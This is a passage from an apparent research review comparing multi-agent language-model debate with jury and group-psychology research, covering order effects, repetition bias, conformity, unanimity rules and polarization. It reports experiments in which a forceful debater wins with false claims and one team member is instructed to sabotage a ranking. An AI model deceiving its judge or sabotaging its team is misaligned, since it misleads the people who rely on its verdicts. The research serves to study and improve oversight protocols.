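after opposing evidence: new belief = old belief − *s* × old belief

Suppose a judge starts at 50% and reads one argument for A and one against it, both with a strength of 0.5. If the argument for A comes first, belief in A rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. In the reverse order, it falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The last speaker wins in both cases. By Bayes' rule, two equally strong opposing arguments should leave the judge at 50% in either order.

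Stronger arguments make the effect larger. With a strength of 0.8, the judge ends at 18% or 82%, depending on the order. If both arguments support A, their order makes no difference, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes this last prediction for auditors, who also receive evidence piece by piece.

Experiments support the model for conflicting evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that later evidence had more influence, especially when the pieces were far apart in value, and that training participants in the task did not eliminate the effect. Professionals can show order effects too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which physicians reached different diagnoses depending on whether they saw laboratory results or the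 physical examination first.

Early evidence can also have the advantage, particularly if a judge commits to a view. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a mock trial in which giving a tentative verdict partway through influenced students' final verdicts. The language models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment likewise became more confident in an answer after seeing that they had given it. Asking a judge for a provisional verdict after the opening statements might therefore help whoever was ahead at that point.

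### Whether longer arguments win

A debater can be "loud" by writing at length, sounding certain or repeating itself, and the evidence differs for each. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave a calm, truthful agent and a forceful, untruthful one the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. Each debate used the same model for both debaters and the judge, chosen from five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

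The experiment measured how often judges were misled, giving more weight to confident errors. By this measure, most judges did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, Mistral 7B did worse again, while Phi-4 14B stayed fairly reliable. Very short arguments may leave out facts the judge needs, and long ones give a persuasive debater more room for rhetoric. Both sides always had the same word limit, so the experiment can't show whether the longer of two arguments wins.

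Xu and colleagues' data suggest that writing more gives an agent little extra influence over its peers. The researchers told some agents to be extraverted and others introverted. The extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications, but a side given either personality prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence. Critics in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment learned to win by writing more, but they trained against a judge that favoured length.

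### Whether confident speakers win

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and stated how confident they were. Each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. Changing may have been reasonable, since confident critiques may also be better ones, and the experiment could not separate the effect of confidence from that of quality. But in 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

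Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested the effect of stated confidence scores separately from that of the arguments. Their agents solved puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and only some panels could see their members' confidence scores. The estimated gain in accuracy from seeing the scores was 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3, so the study found no clear effect but could have missed a modest one. This fits Zhu and colleagues' concern that agents may ignore such scores unless trained to use them. But hiding the scores does not hide a confident tone, which Agarwal and Khanna varied.

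Asking agents for confidence scores may also make them give in more easily. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested models over several rounds of persuasion. Asking them to state their confidence with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, the opposite of what psychologists have found in people. Anyone running a protocol that collects confidence scores should therefore check whether its agents have become easier to persuade.

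For human judges, a debater's skill may matter more than its apparent certainty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well people and language models persuaded a person of true or false claims. In one experiment, human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, but language models did not. Across the conversations with language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who started out unsure. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. Judged debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone, so its judges will often resemble the unsure group, although they would also hear an opposing debater.

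### Whether repetition wins

The evidence is clearest for repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, and named a source for each. The models generally trusted a government agency more than a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media claim in three ways and measured how far the models' preference shifted, in percentage points of probability:

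| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the claim | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same claim printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named above a single copy | 6.2 |

A second copy of the social media claim from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a copy from a second user, and in both cases all 13 models came to prefer the claim. Naming a second user above a single copy had little effect. The models evidently responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many sources supported it.

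These models had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, and nobody was debating, so the effect may be smaller in a real debate. But in a debate, a stubborn debater restates its case every round, and agents that give way repeat the answer they have adopted. A model with this bias would treat all this repetition as new support.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the bias but usually did not restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities with and without the repeated text, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When a government source competed with an unattributed claim, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the government source.

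### Simultaneous turns and shuffled lists

In peer debate, collecting every agent's answer before any agent reads another's removes the first speaker's advantage. The order of the collected answers can still matter, so a protocol can also shuffle the list separately for each agent. Suppose seven of ten agents start with the right answer, and all ten are the hypothetical agents that adopt whatever they read last. If they all read the same randomly ordered list, nearly all of them copy its last entry, so the group is right 70% of the time. With a separate shuffle for each agent, their mistakes partly cancel out, and the group has a right majority 85% of the time and a tie another 10%. A vote on the first answers would have been right every time, so shuffling limits the damage from such agents but doesn't justify having them debate.

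### Swapped transcripts

When debaters write their turns simultaneously, the judge can read the same arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this in a second set of debates. They could not do it when debaters spoke one after the other, because swapping the order would put the second debater's replies before the arguments they answered. The alternative for such debates is to hold a new debate with the speaking order reversed and each debater on the same side.

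Suppose the arguments favour A by odds of 3 to 2, but the judge doubles the odds for whichever side it reads last. With A last, the odds for A are 3 to 1, and with B last they are 3 to 4, so the verdict depends on the order. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root recovers the correct figure:

√(3 × 0.75) = 1.5

This works only if the judge gives probabilities and the bias is equally strong in both orders. If the judge gives only verdicts and the two orders produce opposite ones, the user at least knows that order decided the case.

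### Equal length and a right of reply

A shared word limit stops a debater from winning by writing more, but Agarwal and Khanna's judges still accepted forceful false claims under one. Debaters can also repeat arguments within the limit. A protocol could merge repeated arguments into one and list the agents that support it, the format that shifted Schuster and colleagues' models least. But those models also gave little weight to a second source that could have been independent, so the prompt should identify agents that reached the same conclusion separately.

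Agarwal and Khanna's truthful agent had no chance to reply, so their results probably overstate how well a forceful falsehood would do in a full debate. Giving one side a reply also gives it the last word, and a further reply only passes that advantage to the other side. Debaters can instead take turns examining each other's arguments, then submit closing statements at the same time, with no new claims allowed. The judge can read the two closing statements in both orders, even when the order of the rest of the transcript is fixed.

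## Can a correct minority survive? Evidence from juries

Discussion can improve on a majority vote only if an outnumbered agent with the right answer sometimes holds out and persuades the others. Researchers have studied outnumbered jurors since the 1950s. In most trials, nobody can check whether the verdict is right, so jury research shows how often minorities prevail but not how often they are right.

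### How often the first majority wins

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed each jury's first ballot. The side with the majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found about the same rate.

The 90% figure combines narrow majorities with lopsided ones. Devine and colleagues also added up the results for juries of six, nearly all of them mock juries:

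| Jurors' first preferences | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 guilty, 1 not guilty | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 guilty, 2 not guilty | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 guilty, 3 not guilty | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 guilty, 4 not guilty | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 guilty, 5 not guilty | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

A lone juror for acquittal almost never won over the other five, but two jurors won over the other four in a fifth of juries. Part of this difference may come from the cases, since weak evidence tends to produce closer splits.

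Real juries overturn strong majorities about as rarely. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports a survey of 382 serious criminal trials in four American jurisdictions. Of 89 juries whose first ballot strongly favored conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 whose first ballot strongly favored acquittal, 3 convicted. However, four in ten jurors said their jury first voted in the middle of deliberations or later. Many first ballots therefore already reflected some persuasion, so Kalven and Zeisel were too quick to conclude that deliberation hardly matters.

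Majorities may win partly because they supply more arguments. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which two members of a two-thirds majority argued for the opposite verdict. Jurors changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many jurors had originally supported it. In a debate among copies of one model, a larger faction will often produce the same argument several times, so merging repeated arguments would also protect minorities.

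### How the standard of proof helps one side

Minorities for acquittal do better than minorities for conviction. *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* (MacCoun and Kerr, 1988) combined 12 studies. Two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time when they favored acquittal, but only 67% when they favored conviction.

They then tested a possible cause with groups of four that started evenly split. The side for acquittal had the advantage when the instructions required proof beyond reasonable doubt, but not when the groups only had to decide which side had the stronger evidence. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, re-analysed three studies of real juries and also found an advantage for acquittal, though a smaller one.

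The standard of proof also seems to affect who holds out. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used the same survey of criminal trials, in which nearly 3,500 jurors reported the verdict they would have returned alone. In 38% of juries, at least one juror privately disagreed with the verdict or, if the jury hung, with the majority. Among these 351 jurors, 35% of those who would have acquitted held out until the jury hung, compared with 12.5% of those who would have convicted. The other 269 went along with the majority. Some of them may have been reporting the view they held before the discussion changed it, but the figures suggest that unanimous juries often include someone who privately disagrees.

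A debate protocol can set a standard of proof too. If a panel may approve a program only when nobody can point to an unanswered bug, a lone critic has the same advantage as a juror arguing for acquittal. The rule also helps critics who are wrong, so it makes sense only where approving a bad program does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Ordinary exam questions have no such difference between errors, so a minority has to persuade the others by argument alone.

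### Voting first or reviewing the evidence first

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared how juries organise their discussion. They recruited 69 mock juries from real jury pools in Massachusetts and showed them all the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial (Saltzburg, 1985, *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*). A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten, and a third needed eight.

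Hastie and colleagues classified 28% of the juries as verdict-driven. These juries voted as soon as they sat down, and members then cited evidence for the verdict they had chosen. Another 35%, the evidence-driven juries, first worked out together what had happened and voted late. The rest mixed the two styles.

Devine and colleagues expect an early vote to divide a jury into factions and put growing pressure on the smaller one. They suggest that judges tell jurors to discuss the evidence fully before they vote. Waters and Hans's survey complicates this advice, because holdouts came disproportionately from juries that had voted early. An early vote may make both sides less willing to change their minds. A late vote leaves fewer dissenters, but the survey can't show whether the jurors who stopped dissenting were convinced by the evidence or worn down by the others.

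Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises research by Kerr and Jung (2018), who found that discussing a case before formal deliberation can bias the verdict. A group should therefore have all the evidence before it starts to discuss any of it.

Most peer debates are verdict-driven, since every agent announces an answer before the discussion starts. A debate would become evidence-driven if agents posted their evidence and kept their conclusions private, which is the remedy suggested for cascades.

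A group's voting procedure also affects how its members vote. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment with six-person mock juries that started evenly split. Juries acquitted 61% of the time when the jurors for conviction voted first, 69% when everyone voted at once, and 75% when the jurors for acquittal voted first. In votes taken before any discussion, a juror for acquittal who had just heard three guilty votes was five times as likely to switch as one who voted at the same time as everyone else.

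The evidence for secret ballots is weaker. In one comparison of public and secret voting, secrecy did not affect verdicts when the evidence clearly favoured one side. In close cases, public voting made six-person juries less likely to hang but twelve-person juries more likely to hang.

### Why unanimity can make jurors vote against their own evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can weaken the minority on a jury if jurors think strategically, even though the rule lets a single juror block a verdict.

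Take twelve jurors who vote once, without talking. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror has one independent piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. All of them want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. A conviction needs twelve votes, and anything less is an acquittal. A juror whose evidence points to innocence could reason like this:

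1. My vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty.
2. If they follow their evidence, eleven guilty votes mean eleven pieces of evidence for guilt.
3. My own evidence cancels one of them, which leaves odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of guilt.
4. In the only case where my vote matters, I should therefore vote guilty.

If everyone reasons this way, a guilty vote no longer shows what evidence a juror has. At the equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty and the others do so 82% of the time. Eleven guilty votes are then just weak enough as evidence for one contrary piece to balance them. These are the resulting errors:

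| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | By their own evidence | Under 0.0001% | 99% |
| 12 | Strategically | 21% | 48% |
| 7 | By their own evidence | 4% | 12% |

When jurors vote strategically, unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than a simple majority does. Under a simple majority, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. A stricter standard of proof reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If jurors want to be 90% sure before they convict, those with evidence of innocence still vote guilty about half the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that as jurors are added, the risk of convicting an innocent defendant approaches zero under less demanding rules but not under unanimity.

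Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) objected that real juries differ from this model in two ways. First, a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. A juror's vote can therefore also be decisive when the other eleven vote to acquit, so jurors can't assume that their vote matters only if everyone else has evidence of guilt.

Second, jurors talk before they vote. Suppose they first hold a non-binding poll, and all need the same strength of evidence to convict. None of them gains by lying, so the poll reveals all twelve pieces of evidence. All twelve then vote guilty if at least seven pieces point to guilt, and the errors fall to 4% and 12% even though the verdict must still be unanimous. The poll becomes unreliable when jurors have different standards, because a juror who would convict on weak evidence may overstate it.

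The debate experiments described so far give no evidence that language models work out when their vote would be decisive. The strategic problem is therefore more relevant to agents that developers train to maximise a group's reward. As with jurors, the remedy would be to have agents report their own evidence before any vote that counts.

### Debates that run until everyone agrees

If agents give in simply because a disagreement continues, the greater danger of a consensus rule is that it prolongs the discussion until someone does. Suppose one agent has the right answer and the others share a wrong one. In each round, the dissenter has a 20% chance of giving in and a 5% chance of persuading the others, and otherwise nothing changes.

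| Outcome | Stop after three rounds | Continue until all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer wins | 12% | 20% |
| Dissenter gives in | 46% | 80% |
| Disagreement remains | 42% | 0% |

The extra rounds turn most of the remaining disagreements into unanimous errors.

Courts treat disagreement as a possible outcome. Hans and colleagues put the average hung jury rate in large urban state courts at 6.2%. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, juries hung in 10% of cases that the judge considered close, compared with 2% of cases that were clear and easy to understand, so failure to agree was a sign of a difficult case. A debate protocol could likewise return "no agreement" and pass the question to a person instead of ordering another round.

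### What one ally changes

Kalven and Zeisel noticed that jurors who ended up holding out alone had usually started with allies. They concluded that holdouts seemed to need "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". Their sample of hung juries was small, but the psychologist Solomon Asch had found a similar effect in experiments published in 1951 and 1956.

Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the error about a third of the time, although people who judged alone almost never made it. When one assistant gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often. If that ally later joined the majority, conformity returned almost to its earlier level. A debater that capitulates may therefore cause its former allies to capitulate too.

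A protocol can help allies find each other. In a Japanese experiment that Devine and colleagues review, mock juries of six considered a death sentence that four members favoured and two opposed. Juries that deliberated as one group usually chose death. Others first met in two groups of three, with both opponents in the same group, where they were the majority. These juries never chose death and generally failed to agree, so the separate meetings preserved the minority's position but seldom won over the other members.

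Wynn and colleagues found that agents most often abandoned right answers when no other agent shared them, which suggests that allies matter for models too. But a protocol that guarantees every minority an ally protects wrong answers as well as right ones. An ally that is a different model, or that solves the problem by another method, is also more useful than a second copy of the dissenter.

### Sincere and assigned dissenters

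When nobody disagrees, an organiser can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this technique with a dissenter who believed in the minority position. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates, and the paper concluded that role-playing is a poor substitute for sincere disagreement.

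The 1984 jury experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since jurors responded to arguments from people who had been assigned to make them. But those jurors presumably did not know about the assignment. People may discount a devil's advocate's objections, even good ones, because they know the advocate is playing a role.

Hiding the assignment creates another problem in a debate, because other agents would treat the advocate's choice of answer as evidence. Announcing the role is more honest and lets the agents judge the arguments alone. We don't know whether models discount announced advocates as people do. Keeping the role secret did not make Qian's models easy to persuade, though those debates were about opinions.

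### How models respond to a unanimous majority

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) ran an experiment much like Asch's on 11 language models. Their test set, BenchForm, contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or an understanding of language. The tested model answered last, after six scripted peers.

| Model | Own errors corrected when all peers were right | Right answers lost when all peers were wrong | Right answers lost to wrong peers with a good record |
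|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 56% | 29% | 31% |
| Llama-3-70B | 36% | 15% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29% | 10% | 15% |

In the last column, the prompt also included five earlier questions that the peers had answered correctly. Following peers with such a record is partly reasonable, so not all of those losses are capitulation. The first two columns are encouraging because all three models adopted right answers much more readily than wrong ones. One likely reason is that they were less sure of their wrong answers.

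Weng and colleagues also tested peers who had been wrong on the earlier questions but were now right. Five of the larger models then gave up an average of 47% of their own right answers, even though every peer agreed with those answers. This isn't conformity, because the models moved away from the majority. They may have distrusted their peers, or they may have continued a pattern, since the earlier questions in the prompt showed the tested model disagreeing with its peers every time.

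One dissenter among the six peers did not reliably help. Qwen2-72B abandoned about 30% of its right answers when all six peers disagreed with it and about 40% when only five did. This is the opposite of Asch's result, but here the peer that gave the right answer had been the only one to get the earlier questions wrong, so there was good reason to discount its answer.

Instructions had mixed effects. Asking models to double-check their answers cut Llama-3-70B's losses to peers with a good record from 44% to 23% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 31% to 45%. Telling models to think independently reduced their losses but also made them accept fewer right answers from peers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

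### Teams that dilute their expert

BenchForm's peers followed a script, so a model with the right answer could not persuade them. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four different models talk freely for four rounds and then vote. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

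| Test | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert. They define the expert as whichever member was right on each question, so they are comparing real teams with a hypothetical one that always picks the right member's answer. Compared with their best single model, teams lost two points or less on four of the five tests. With only 100 questions per test, differences that small could be due to chance.

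The results for Humanity's Last Exam suggest that a correct minority can survive discussion. GPT-5 scored 29% alone, and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. Voting lost most of GPT-5's correct answers, but discussion doubled the team's score to 28%, so GPT-5 must often have persuaded the weaker models that outnumbered it. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a team of older and weaker models scored only slightly higher with discussion than with voting, and remained ten points below its best member.

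The researchers also told teams which member was the expert on each question. This raised scores on four tests, but all five teams still fell 2 to 12 points short of the imaginary team. No real team would have this help, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the expert. Even so, the other members sometimes rejected the expert's correct answer.

Compromise was easier to observe in tasks where teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival, for example after a crash on the Moon. The models were GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one member received information from NASA's experts. In the Moon task, that member had an average error of 15.0 when working alone. The error was 25.4 for a team that knew who the expert was and 16.2 for a team in which all four members had the information. Discussion itself added little error, so the rest came from mixing informed and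 uninformed opinions. In one exchange, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, but a teammate still proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise.

Compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's, as simple averaging shows. If an expert correctly ranks an item third and three others rank it ninth, the average is 7.5. With seven others, it is 8.25, so the expert has less influence in a larger team. If three members correctly rank the item third and a saboteur ranks it fifteenth, the average is 6. With seven correct members, it is 4.5. Pappu and colleagues found that larger teams fell further behind their expert, and that one member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little harm. A team can resist sabotage this way without being able to tell experts from saboteurs.

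### Which jury practices would help models

Private voting should transfer to AI debate, but in a stricter form than juries use. A jury's secret ballot protects people who fear disapproval by hiding who voted for what, but it still announces the count. For models, the protocol has to hide the count as well, since a tally alone can start a cascade of switches to the majority.

Reviewing evidence before stating verdicts should help models that can check the evidence. People who work on a mathematics problem together can often recognise a correct solution once someone demonstrates it, and GPT-5's success with its teammates suggests that models sometimes can too. For models that judge arguments poorly, as GPT-4o did in Hao and colleagues' experiment, withholding verdicts would remove the pressure to agree with the majority, but a plausible bad argument could still mislead them.

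Guaranteeing an outnumbered agent an ally is promising but unproven. Asch's participants may have needed reassurance that they would not stand out alone, and this may not apply to models. An experiment could settle the question by giving one outnumbered agent an ally with a good record, a bad record or none, and testing correct and incorrect minorities equally often. A useful ally would help correct minorities more than incorrect ones.

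The unanimity rule depends most on human motives. It protects a minority only if dissenters care enough about the verdict to endure the argument, as jurors who fear convicting an innocent person may. A model has nothing comparable at stake unless training has given it a reason to hold out, and promising a payoff did not make Wynn and colleagues' agents keep more of their right answers. Without such a reason, a dissenting model may not use the veto that unanimity gives it, and the majority has more rounds to wear it down.

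## Does discussion push groups towards extremes?

Group polarization happens when discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. For example, three reviewers who each think a program is probably safe may leave a discussion almost certain of it. Nobody has capitulated, because nobody argued the other side. Polarization alone can't cause a collapse, since it pushes a group towards the answer most members already prefer. But if that answer is wrong, polarization makes the majority more confident in it and a correction less likely.

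### Risk, attitudes and damages

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) traces the research to experiments by James Stoner, who gave groups of management students 12 problems about risk. In one, they stated how likely a new company must be to succeed before someone should leave a secure job to join it. The students answered privately, agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again. Twelve of the 13 groups moved towards risk. Of the private judgements, 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious and 45% stayed the same.

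Groups became more cautious on other problems, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Researchers eventually noticed that groups moved in the direction they already leaned, and moved further if they started further from the middle. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) found the same pattern when they compared opinion ratings from before and after a discussion. Sunstein's other examples include French citizens who became more critical of American economic aid after discussing it.

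In the largest study, *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had more than 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service deliberate on damages in over 500 mock juries. Awards were systematically higher than the median amount each jury's members had favoured before deliberating. The researchers call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards over arguments for lower ones.

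However, comparing a jury's award with the median of its members' preferences can exaggerate the effect of discussion. Sunstein imagines a jury whose members favour $1 million at the median and $1.5 million on average. If that jury awarded the average, it would exceed the median by half, although no argument had made anyone more severe. Ratings on a bounded punishment scale are clearer evidence of polarization, because a few enormous figures can't distort them. On that scale, juries moved further in the direction they already favoured, whether severe or mild.

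### Why like-minded groups move

Psychologists have two main explanations. According to persuasive-arguments theory, people who lean the same way know more arguments for their side than against it, and discussion pools these arguments. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a policy that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it. After the discussion, each knows six arguments for the policy and one against, and all three may favour it more strongly than any of them did before.

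This can be rational. If three agents are each 70% sure of an answer because of separate, independent evidence, and they had no reason to prefer either answer beforehand, the combined odds are

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

and all three should be about 93% sure. If they all relied on the same evidence, as copies of one model often do, they should stay at 70%.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want to compare well with the rest of the group, for instance by being reasonably bold, but they don't know what counts as bold until they hear the others. Those who find that they compare badly then adjust their positions. Sunstein cites as support an experiment in which people who only learned one another's positions shifted about half as far as people who also discussed them. But he points out that other people's positions are also information about what is right, so the shift need not come from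 concern for one's image. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

The two explanations suggest different remedies for models. Hiding the agents' positions would stop them from comparing positions, but an unbalanced set of arguments would still push the group in one direction. To correct that imbalance, the protocol needs a step that finds arguments the group has missed.

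### What averaging can and cannot do

People who only conformed would move towards the middle of the group, so neither explanation treats polarization as simple conformity. The DeGroot model, published in 1974, formalizes this kind of conformity. In each round, every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of all the agents' beliefs, including its own, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.

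Suppose three agents give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and in each round every agent moves to the average of all three. They all reach 0.5 in the first round and stay there. If one of the agents at 0.3 never moves, the other two still reach 0.5 in the first round, but then fall to 0.43, 0.39 and eventually 0.3. If the agent at 0.9 never moves, all three end at 0.9, even though the other two both started at 0.3. When the other agents yield, a single agent that never moves determines the group's final answer, whether or not it is right.

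The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 adds attachment to first opinions. In a simple version, an agent has a susceptibility *s* between 0 and 1, and

new belief = *s* × group average + (1 − *s*) × first belief

If *s* is 0.5 for all three agents, they settle at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, so they move closer together but still disagree. Suppose instead that only the agent starting at 0.9 is attached to its first belief, with *s* = 0.5, while the others have *s* = 1. After two rounds, the other two give the answer a probability of 0.57, so both now favour an answer they initially rejected. All three eventually reach 0.9. An agent that is only slightly attached to its first answer can therefore win over a group of capitulating agents if the discussion lasts long enough.

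A weighted average always lies within the range of the beliefs that go into it, so averaging alone can't take the group beyond its initial range, however readily agents yield. Capitulation, in which an agent gives opponents too much influence, is therefore a different failure from polarization, which can occur when everyone agrees from the start.

### Telling the two apart in a transcript

Suppose three agents start out 60%, 70% and 80% sure of the same answer. Their final beliefs narrow down what happened:

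| Final beliefs | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | Averaging |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | Yielding to the most confident agent, or polarization |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | Polarization, or a justified response to new evidence |

It is often difficult to tell polarization from yielding, because yielding alone makes a group's average more extreme if the member with the most extreme view is also the most stubborn. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment for language models. Four agents start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discuss a question until they agree. Since one agent already holds the highest possible rating, a shift in the average alone can't show whether the others polarized or gave in to that agent. Starting ratings of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would allow the group to agree on a higher rating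 than any member started with.

The same experiment also tests possible causes of polarization by adding a sentence to every agent's instructions. One version tells agents that they would rather not hold the group up. The researchers predicted that this would reduce polarization, whereas it should increase polarization if conformity were the cause.

A transcript can also help distinguish capitulation from polarization. An agent has probably capitulated if it drops its position right after an objection, without answering the objection or citing a new reason. Polarization is more likely if agents on the same side keep adding arguments and all become more certain. An investigator should check whether those arguments are new. Agents should also state their beliefs privately before and after the discussion, because what they tell the group may differ from what they would answer alone.

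Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, used private answers in this way. They gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and put them in groups of five to debate questions about international relations. Lone dissenters returned to their original opinion in 47% of cases. In about 43% of those cases, they had expressed a different opinion during the debate, so a transcript alone would have overstated how many agents had changed their opinion.

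Private answers are also noisy. Even when all five agents started with the same opinion, 29% gave a different one afterwards. Across all debates, about 16% of the final opinions appeared neither in the agents' first answers nor in the discussion. These rates come from GPT-3.5, which is outdated, so they may not hold for newer models.

### Debates on contested questions

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 debates on universal basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender wage gap. Debaters argued for assigned sides over three turns. After each turn, a neutral GPT-4o agent chose the debater it found most persuasive. The researchers varied how many debaters each side had and whether those debaters used the larger or smaller of two models from the same company.

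When two debaters faced one and all three used the same model, the neutral agent supported the larger side in 58% to 72% of turns. The researchers interpret this as conformity to the majority. But the neutral agent was choosing one debater out of three, so a random choice would have favored the larger side 67% of the time. The result is weak evidence that the agent supported that side because it was larger.

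The effect of model quality is harder to dismiss. The neutral agent favoured a single debater using the larger model over two using the smaller one in 58% to 66% of turns, compared with 33% expected by chance. The larger model may have made better arguments, and because the questions have no right answers, we can't tell whether the neutral agent was too easily persuaded.

The same study has only anecdotal evidence of polarization. In one debate about elite education, with eight debaters against one, the larger side began by suggesting a balance between elite and public schools and ended by calling for elite education to be abolished. Outnumbered or weaker debaters sometimes used an option to declare "complete agreement" with their opponents, which ended the debate. They capitulated even though they had been instructed to defend a side, and this can happen in the same debate as polarization.

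### Groups that end on one side

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of discussion more carefully. They gave 25 agents positions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, ranging from strongly against (−1) to strongly for (+1). Twelve started on each side and one was neutral. All agents in a run used the same small open model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Over ten rounds, each agent read the arguments of either all the others or its neighbours in a network. In control runs, the same agents each reread only their own arguments.

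The variance in agents' positions, a measure of how widely their opinions differ, fell by 44% when agents worked alone and by 70% to 86% in groups, depending on the network. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 among agents working alone. In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that still had a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, every agent ended at the same extreme.

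Equal averaging can't explain those 21 discussions, because it would have brought a balanced group close to neutral. But several agents started at each extreme, so the others could have reached an extreme by yielding to them. This is not group polarization in the usual sense, because the groups had no initial lean to amplify. The results show that discussion can produce an extreme consensus from an even split, but they don't identify the mechanism.

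The model's own opinion may influence where a group ends up. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view at the end of each discussion with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65% to 76% of cases, even though the agents had started with different evidence and positions. Agents that share a model may therefore drift towards its opinion despite their assigned roles. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* likewise found that small biases can grow when agents influence one another, and that mixing agents with different behaviour reduces the risk.

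### Newer models differ widely

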